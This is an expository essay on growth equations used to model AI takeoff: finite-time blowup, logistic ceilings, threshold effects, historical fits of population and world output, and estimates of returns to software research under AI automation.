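# Finite-time blowup, logistic curves and phase transitions as models of AI takeoff

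## The growth curves behind the models of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness in research to far beyond it. Its length depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems take on more of the research. People who model this loop mostly borrow their equations from economics and the study of populations. In some of these equations, the growing quantity reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time blowup. In others, it grows faster and faster and then levels off. In still others, growth dies out if a single number is below a critical value and takes hold if the number is above it.

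The idea that such a loop might run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" will clearly occur once a machine is good enough to design a better one. His better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

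Good's argument leaves out how hard each further improvement is. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a sequence in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain over infinitely many generations is only about 21 percent. An explosion requires a further premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as an open quantitative problem. Choosing a growth equation means making a specific guess about those returns.

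### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let A be the level of AI technology. In most of the models, A means algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing an AI needs to reach a given capability. The growth rate of A, usually given in percent per year, is its speed of change divided by its present level, (dA/dt)/A. If the growth rate g stays constant, A doubles every 0.69/g years, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) uses this rule to convert Moore's law, a doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, to a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year.

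The simplest equation for a feedback loop makes the speed of progress depend on a power of the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the constant k sets the pace of growth, and the loop exponent p measures how strongly the current level of A affects its own increase. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^(p−1). As A increases, this rate falls if p is less than 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is greater than 1.

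When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress need not stop (with p = 0 it follows a straight line, with p = 1/2 the square of time), but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, the growth rate is the constant k and A grows exponentially, as A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Economists call this a knife-edge case, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, because a small change in p in either direction destroys it. When p is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Growth of that sort is superexponential, and for this particular equation it is also hyperbolic, the shape that Heinz von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960: the curve turns vertical at a finite date. (Other equations allow superexponential growth with no blowup.)

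The date comes from adding up the time that each small step takes. At level A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Summed from today's level up to infinity, these times come to A^(1−p)/((p−1)k). Since today's growth rate g equals kA^(p−1), that simplifies to

remaining time to blowup = 1/((p−1)g)

The sum is finite only because the later steps take so little time. If p is 1 or less, it grows without limit. Each doubling of A multiplies g by 2^(p−1), so by the same formula it divides the remaining time by 2^(p−1). The time needed for each successive doubling shrinks by the same factor.

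The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a well-known example in 1985, which Chalmers recounts. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series is over after four years. This is the equation with p = 2 and a starting growth rate of 25 percent a year, since 1/(1 × 0.25) = 4. Other exponents, from the same starting rate, give very different dates:

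| Loop exponent p | Time to blowup | First doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 2.8 years | 1 |
| 1.1 | 40 years | 2.7 years | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.3 years | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4 years | 2.0 years | 0.50 |

After seeing only one doubling, a forecaster would have to distinguish a doubling time of 2.8 years from one of 2.7 to know whether a blowup is coming. The exponent p also determines how much of the growth comes just before the blowup. Halfway to the blowup date, A has only doubled if p is 2, but has risen about a thousandfold if p is 1.1.

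The value of p also depends on how AI progress is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Less drastic changes of scale also change p. If A follows the equation with p = 2, then the square of A follows it with p = 1.5, although both blow up at the same time. An exponent estimated on one measure of AI progress therefore does not apply to another without conversion.

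### Growth with a ceiling

Resources run out, and so may discoveries. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, considers a universe with a finite stock of useful facts, in which new ones become harder to find as the known ones pile up. The matching equation is the logistic one:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. The growth rate is k times the bracket, so it is 99 percent of k when A is 1 percent of K, and 90 percent of k when A is 10 percent of K. The curve visibly bends only around the midpoint, where A is half of K and the growth rate is half of k. After that, the yearly gains shrink and A slowly approaches K.

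The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential because the ceiling has almost no effect there, so early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. If two technologies have the same k, but one has a ceiling a thousand times its present level and the other a million times, their growth rates today differ by about a tenth of one percent of k, which is far too little to measure.

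Growth can be hyperbolic at first and still have a ceiling. Subtracting a similar braking term from the equation with p above 1 gives a curve that follows a hyperbola for a while and then flattens. It could flatten well short of any ultimate limit on intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible lower ceilings, including those set by the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and gaps in the available training data.

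### Thresholds

The same equation can describe an epidemic that grows and one that dies out. Suppose an infection lasts ten days and each infected person passes it to R others on average, where R is the reproduction number. While most people are still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, follows dI/dt = (R−1)I/10, with time in days. If R is 1.1, cases grow by 1 percent a day and double in about 70 days. If R is 0.9, cases shrink by 1 percent a day and the outbreak dies out. A change in R of less than a fifth reverses the outcome because it crosses 1. For AI research, the corresponding quantity is the recursive reproduction number, which is the strength of AI's feedback on research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

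Yudkowsky makes the point with a nuclear reactor instead. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled in a tenth of a second. Once each neutron leads to more than one new one on average, the speed of the reaction thus depends heavily on the generation time, which in AI research means the time from an improvement in AI to its use in producing the next improvement.

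Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. He then gives considerations for different values of the multiplication factor, though none of them measures it for AI. A factor below 1 would make sense if each equal step in performance needed exponentially more computing. A factor slightly above 1 would fit the record of the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. The argument for a factor well above 1 is that human ancestors made large cognitive gains without needing exponentially more evolutionary time for each step, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster or larger brains, as an AI could.

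The reproduction number and the loop exponent are different quantities. A reproduction number that stays at 1.1, with a fixed generation time, gives exponential growth without finite-time blowup.

### The idea production function

Nobody can read p directly off an AI company's accounts. Economists do, however, have an equation for research in general, which Jones introduced in 1995 and which most of the recent models of takeoff take as their starting point:

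dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function, where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research team of constant size can sustain the same percentage growth rate forever. If β is 1, the team's percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r.

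If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the power of A is below 1, so the growth rate of A falls towards zero. For A to grow at a steady rate, the number of researchers must keep growing, and in the long run A grows r times as fast as that number. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because technology comes from the work of researchers inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes from outside.

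According to Jones, chip density kept growing at 35 percent a year under Moore's law while the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold from the early 1970s, which implies a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, β is nearer 3, assuming that λ is 1. Under the same assumption, the returns to research, r, are about 5 for chips and a third for the economy, so the returns in one field are a poor guide to those in another.

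Estimates of r are uncertain even within a single field. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain that it is hard to choose what to count as research input. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. Often no measure of input fits the record of progress significantly better than the assumption that research effort has no effect. The data are presumably too poor to show the effect, but this means that published values of r should have wide error bars.

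If AI systems do the research, L depends on A, because more efficient AI provides more research labour from the same chips. The extra labour can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that growth on a fixed stock of computing power is hyperbolic when r is above 1. It finds the evidence inconclusive on whether AI software meets this condition, but strong enough to justify preparing for that possibility.

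### Infinity as a sign that the model has stopped working

No modeller expects A to reach infinity in reality. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, say that basic physics rules out both infinite output in finite time and eternal exponential growth. They do take seriously a path that resembles one of these curves until land, energy or some other input runs short.

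Some growth theorists have gone further and rejected any equation that produces an infinity. Sandberg describes one argument that knowledge should neither become infinite at a future date nor start from zero at a past one. Of the three regimes, only exact exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg replies, rightly it seems, that so simple a model need not hold for all time, and that one that eventually fails may still describe the present and near future well. In Solomonoff's example, A reaches a thousand times its starting level about a day and a half before the blowup. One may doubt that the equation still holds long before that point and yet accept what it implies for the first two or three years.

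How much of the curve to trust is an empirical question. If the ceiling is high enough, a hyperbola that fits for only a few years could still cover an enormous range of capability.

### Warning time and policy levers

One practical way to compare such different models is by their warning time, the interval between the first reliable sign of a regime and the moment when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Calculating it requires specifying both the sign and the level. In Solomonoff's example, if the level is a hundredfold rise in A and the sign is a second doubling that takes half as long as the first, the sign appears after three years and the warning time is about eleven and a half months. Exponential growth from the same 25 percent a year would take more than 18 years from the start to reach that level.

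A policy lever is something a government or company can change that alters a quantity in the model. Which lever matters most depends on the equation. With p above 1, a cut in research computing that halves k doubles the time left before the blowup, from four years to eight in the example, but only bringing p down to 1 or below prevents the blowup. On a logistic curve, lowering the ceiling K barely changes early progress but greatly changes where progress ends. Where there is a threshold, a lever's effect depends on the starting point. Cutting the reproduction number by 0.2 stops the growth if the number was 1.1 but only slows it if the number was 2.

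## Hyperbolic growth in ten thousand years of population and output

The history of human population and output is the longest record to which anyone has applied the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the number of people alive or the value of what they produce in a year. Over most of that history, the growth rate rose as the total rose, and researchers have fitted exponents well above 1. The best-known blowup date from such a fit was Friday, 13 November 2026.

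### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that a population slows its own growth by using up food and space. That produces a logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. The engineers thought people were different because they communicate. People can join forces against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. Fitting that idea to the 24 estimates gave them

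N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year, so N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. Written as a growth equation, the formula has p = 2.01, nearly the same as in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own development. Its typical error on the 24 estimates was 7 percent, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. The exact day was presumably a joke, as Kremer (1993) remarks in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The formula's values for earlier years can be checked against the actual figures below, which are Kremer's up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

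| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby reported this in a 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula's prediction then quickly overtook the actual population, which was about 8.3 billion when the date passed.

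The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the total. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Under the formula, it should have kept climbing, from 2.1 percent in 1980 to 2.7 percent in 1990, but population grew by 1.8 percent a year over that decade.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

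Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory behind their equation. Michael Kremer supplied one, in three steps. The first concerns production. Output is

Y = A·P^α

where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If α is two thirds, doubling the number of farmers on the same land raises output by only 59 percent, and each of them ends up about a fifth poorer.

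The second step comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore eventually supports more people at the old standard of living. With α at two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

In the third step, people produce ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. An invention, unlike a plough or a field, is of use to everyone at once, so twice as many people means twice as many inventions for all to share. The growth rate of technology is then gP, where g is the research productivity of one person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

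dP/dt = [g/(1−α)]·P²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, the exponent that von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer tested the theory that technology improves faster when population is larger, using population estimates that rise from perhaps 125,000 human ancestors in 1 million BC to about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 3 billion in 1960. If the pace of technological improvement were unrelated to population, the growth rate of population would show no link to its size. Across 37 periods, Kremer found that annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03 points. The fitted line also passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. Restricting the sample to the years after 200 BC hardly changed the slope.

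A second test compared regions instead of dates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger populations should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. According to the summary in Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, five isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. Chance alone would produce that match once in 120 times. But there are only five cases, and, as Davidson notes, Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

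Kremer also considered whether technology might have driven its own growth, independently of population. This would fit the population record only if the speed of technological progress rose with the fourth power of the existing level of technology. The doubling of technology since the Second World War would then have made its growth rate eight times as high, which did not happen. In Kremer's account, the historical feedback loop therefore depended on people to produce new technology.

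### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Rising output stopped raising population growth when richer parents began to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. In the leading economies, birth rates started to fall around 1880 even though incomes were rising. The world average fell from 5.0 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Economists have proposed several reasons, including that higher wages increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children, and that a more technical economy rewards parents who educate a few children well.

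Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Until about 1880, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, and the feedback between them and output was strong enough for growth to accelerate. Since then, extra output has paid for more machines, research and schooling but has not led to more people. The feedback is weaker without labour, and growth in output per person in the richest countries settled at around 2 percent a year.

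In the full version of Kremer's model, the acceleration ends long before anything becomes infinite, because it makes people rich. The simple version assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, which is a fair approximation only while technology improves slowly. Once progress is fast enough, births cannot keep up and income per person starts to rise. Kremer then assumes, in line with the evidence, that population growth declines above a certain income.

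### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, as a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than the number of people. The series runs from 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, to 2019, with an output of $73.6 trillion. (All these amounts are in 1990 dollars.)

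The model in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes the growth rate of output y depend on three terms:

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the feedback from the size of the economy, s sets the pace of that feedback, and δ accounts for depreciation. The loop exponent p is 1 + B.

Roodman added random shocks partly because a smooth curve treats the Black Death as an error in one data point that leaves the next one untouched. In reality a plague lowers output, which slows growth, and the effect carries forward for centuries. Roodman therefore borrowed a method from option pricing, in which shocks arrive continuously and affect everything that follows. The method can also handle the record's uneven spacing, which ranges from 5,000 years between the first two points to nine years between the last two. Twenty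 simulated histories that Roodman started in 10,000 BC show how much chance can matter. One had exploded by 3000 BC, and others had still not done so by AD 5000.

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is 1.55. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median blowup date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. The model's probability of never blowing up is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make a blowup possible but not inevitable. This probability does not account for the chance that the model is wrong.

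Other choices of data give broadly similar results. Fits that reach back a million years give median dates of 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the data after 1950 are by decade or by year. Scaling the ancient figures up or down by their estimated margins of error shifts the date only to 2043 or 2050. The exponent depends more on the statistical method. For population, Roodman's approach gives a p of roughly 1.5, whereas a regression by Kremer implied about 2.

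The model is less accurate on data it was not fitted to. Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier observations, then compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Observations from 1960 onwards have been low relative to the predictions, especially since 1990. If the shocks were truly random, the high values would not cluster around the industrial revolution and the low values in the decades since 1960.

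The recent slowdown also undermines the predicted date. Fitted to data through 2000, Roodman's model gives a median blowup date of 2031. Adding data through 2019 delays it by sixteen years, to 2047. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. If g is that growth rate and p is 1.55, the formula 1/((p−1)g) puts the blowup about 50 years after 2019. For a blowup in 2047, the economy would have needed to be growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. The model infers the growth rate from the size of the economy, and the economy was growing more slowly than the model implies for its size.

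Recent productivity growth may have been slower than exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the idea production function.) In a growth equation for productivity alone, this corresponds to p = 0.

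Roodman takes the blowup as a sign that the world economy is unstable. One of his simulations adds a stock of natural resources that production uses up. Growth accelerates as before, but then the resources run out and output collapses to almost nothing.

### Hanson's growth modes

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modeled the same history as a series of exponential modes, each with a nearly constant growth rate. In his fit, world output doubled about every 224,000 years during the hunting era and about every 900 years during the farming era. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has not reached that pace because industry is still displacing the slower mode before it.

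On this reading, growth stays steady for a very long time and then changes abruptly. In a later blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson estimates that each transition sped up growth more than 150-fold within a quarter of the old doubling time. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so by his reckoning a similar transition would take around five years and end with the economy doubling every few weeks or less. Judging by how many doublings the earlier modes lasted, Hanson considers the next transition overdue and expects it within about a century.

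Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster mode might follow. Hanson extrapolates from two events, and his equations contain nothing that would cause a new mode to appear, so a forecaster cannot use them to tell whether AI or anything else would start one. A forecaster would also have much less to watch for than under a hyperbola, since growth could remain ordinary until a few years before the economy was doubling every month.

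### Is the hyperbola in the data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence that growth accelerated smoothly. He found poor support for what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the first farmers until the 20th century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy.

Much of his case concerns the quality of the data before about 1500. Roodman himself uses error margins of 25 percent for world population in 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures both Kremer and Roodman rely on, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output is even harder to estimate, and for most dates before 1500 Roodman had to fill in income per person by assuming it rose and fell with population. His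 series therefore has average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

Garfinkel's other main objection is that a single rise in growth could produce the whole pattern. Suppose growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, with no upward trend, and then rose once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution. A hyperbola would still fit far better than a single exponential, because the recent observations are so much higher than the rest. Kremer's regression would still find that growth was faster when population was larger. Garfinkel argued that this finding shows only that growth has sped up, which nobody disputes.

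Kremer's table lends this some support. World population was 50 million in 1000 BC and grew by 0.14 percent a year over the next five centuries. Between AD 400 and 600 it was almost four times as large, but it grew by 0.03 percent a year. The growth rate did not exceed 0.14 percent until after AD 1000. Population therefore grew fivefold over two thousand years in the middle of the record with no lasting rise in its growth rate.

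In the online discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that strict proportionality, or p = 2, was the wrong thing to test, since a blowup needs only a p above 1 and his own estimate was 1.55. He also objected to judging curves by eye. Any curve fits any data if the leftover errors can take any form, so a fair comparison needs explicit assumptions about those errors, and Kremer had at least checked his. But Roodman partly conceded the central point, writing that growth may well have accelerated in episodes and that his own model's trouble with the 19th century suggested this.

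Roodman did not accept that episodes make an explosive future less likely. If each of Hanson's modes is a hundred times faster than the last, continuing the sequence leads to ever shorter doubling times and eventually to a blowup as well. He had also not seen a simple equation that generates episodes, whereas the hyperbola follows from ordinary growth theory once every input can grow with output.

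Garfinkel seems to be right that the data cannot distinguish a smooth hyperbola from one or two large steps. The exponent of 1.55 and the date of 2047 therefore deserve little weight as forecasts. But the feedback loop between people and ideas could have operated even if growth rose in steps, and the case for AI-driven growth relies on that loop rather than on the date.

### Machines in place of people

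Davidson argues that AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers, which falling birth rates broke. If AI systems and robots could do any task a human worker does, at lower cost, an economy could use its output to build more of them, as it does with other machines. They would do research as well as production, and they wouldn't need years to grow up. More ideas would again lead to more output, more output to more workers, and more workers to more ideas.

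*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard growth model in which output grows hyperbolically if the returns to research, r, and the exponent on capital add up to more than 1. For the US economy, r is about 0.32. While people do the work, the exponent on capital is only about 0.3, so the sum is 0.62. If machines can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output, so the exponent becomes 1 and the sum is 1.32. An exponent of 0.7 would be enough for hyperbolic growth. Growth could therefore accelerate in this way even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as they have in the US.

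The argument assumes that falling birth rates ended the historical acceleration. If ideas had instead become abruptly harder to find in the 20th century, adding machine researchers might achieve much less. Davidson concluded that the demographic transition was the likelier cause. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating in the 20th century if population had still risen with output, even with the diminishing returns that researchers actually faced. His evidence comes from models, and he does not entirely rule out the other explanation.

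He also takes seriously the possibility that a few essential tasks resist automation. If people insist on human carers, for instance, that part of the economy could hold back the rest. Regulation, mining, transport and the time that physical experiments take could also slow growth. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that a bottleneck of this kind would rule out growth of 30 percent a year.

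Growth of 30 percent a year would double world output in about two years and eight months. In a forecast published in June 2021, Davidson put the chance of such growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth would follow. Without such AI, he thought growth would most likely slow, because the number of researchers could not keep rising as population levelled off.

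The economists in the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find were far more conservative. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average up to 2100. But the survey's organizers showed them growth rates only for the 20th century and did not ask them to consider advanced AI. Two years after Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

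Davidson's first factor is a judgement about AI progress made in 2021, and it is now dated. The second, the chance of explosive growth once machines can replace human workers, depends mainly on bottlenecks in the wider economy. A shorter feedback loop might avoid many of these bottlenecks if better AI software could supply more research labour on existing chips.

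## Growth when AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips

When AI systems do the research, software that halves the computing power each one needs doubles the number that can work on the next improvement using the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this loop a software intelligence explosion if the acceleration sustains itself while the chips and the human workforce stay the same. Real companies would keep adding chips, which would make an explosion more likely than in this simplified case.

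### From research labour to the loop exponent

Suppose that AI systems have taken over all research on AI software. The amount of research labour is then

L = CA

where C is the number of chips running AI researchers and A is algorithmic efficiency. (The unit of labour is the work that one chip does when A equals 1.) Putting this into the idea production function, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

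Because C is fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Each time A doubles, the larger research workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to p being above 1 and to returns to research, r = λ/β, being above 1.

Although the thresholds coincide, r alone does not determine when a blowup happens. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.2 but lowers p to 1.05, which doubles the time to the blowup.

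Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and efficiency triples every year, a growth rate of about 1.1 a year. The formula 1/((p−1)g) then gives a blowup in about 9 years if AI researchers start at today's pace, or about 11 months if automation first makes research ten times faster. With λ at 0.6, a tenfold speed-up takes about 46 times as much research labour. Eth and Davidson think this much labour would be available. They argue that soon after AI can do all of the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

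The initial speed-up also matters if there is no blowup at all. The table shows how long A takes to rise a thousandfold, with β held at 0.5 and λ varying:

| Returns to research r | Loop exponent p | Starting at today's pace | Starting ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.1 years | 10.9 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 years | 5.4 months |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 turns growth that gradually slows into growth that blows up, but only halves the time to a thousandfold gain. The tenfold initial speed-up cuts that time by a factor of ten. The initial speed-up therefore matters at least as much as the exponent in determining whether AI could improve enormously within a year.

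### Estimates of r for software

When growth rates are steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Most published estimates rely on this shortcut or something close to it. Erdil and colleagues found one field, computer chess, with enough data to do better. They converted the rising Elo rating of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, into the equivalent saving in computing. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes.

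Fitting the idea production function to 255 observations gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. This r is below 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. Efficiency had grown 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. The number of tests also tracks the number of experiments more closely than the number of researchers, so the best-measured value of r may not describe what extra researchers would achieve on their own.

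For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a decade or so, which they compared with the number of people publishing on each subject. Their central estimates are all above 1, but each rests on a single observation and on the statistical method's starting assumptions. The observation for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, is very rough, because they took a doubling time of two years from a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

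Eth and Davidson made a similar comparison across several fields of machine learning and computer science. In image recognition, for instance, OpenAI found that the computing needed to run a system at a given level of accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Eth and Davidson concluded that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers behind it, with r between 1 and 4. But efficiency is only part of software progress. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying its GPT-3.5 model to hold a useful conversation, and Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to quantify that improvement.

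Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models by counting research papers on language processing. They acknowledge flaws in their data. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the effort behind their progress. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research effort, which has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would tend to raise r.

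The number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends on the computing needed to run a model, but most earlier estimates use the computing needed to train one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly measures the fall in the computing needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Because this measure covers only a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training. The pooled estimate of efficiency growth is 0.92 a year, against 0.86 for staff at leading AI companies, so r is 1.07.

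| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
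| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1. The estimates also have a bias that more data of the same kind would not remove. They divide the growth of efficiency by the growth in the number of AI researchers, which credits the researchers with all of the progress, including whatever came from the large increase in computing for experiments over the same years.

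### Simulations of the loop

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the loop many times with randomly drawn values for the initial speed-up from automation (2-fold to 32-fold), r (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software could improve before reaching a ceiling (a million-fold to 10^16-fold). They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a chance of about 20 percent that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes the effect of growing computing power.

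The ceiling is the weakest of the three inputs. Davidson set it by asking various people how AI software could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then having others review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumes, which would put more probability on the most dramatic outcomes. The ceiling matters mostly for those outcomes. If efficiency triples and training budgets quadruple each year, three years of progress is a gain of about 1,700-fold, and ten years is about 60 billion-fold. A million-fold ceiling would therefore allow three years of such progress but not ten.

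These simulations begin once AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli models the period before that, when some research tasks still need people. If every task is essential, speeding up the automated ones helps less and less, because people still have to do the rest. An explosion then requires both that efficiency grows fast enough (r above 1) and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough.

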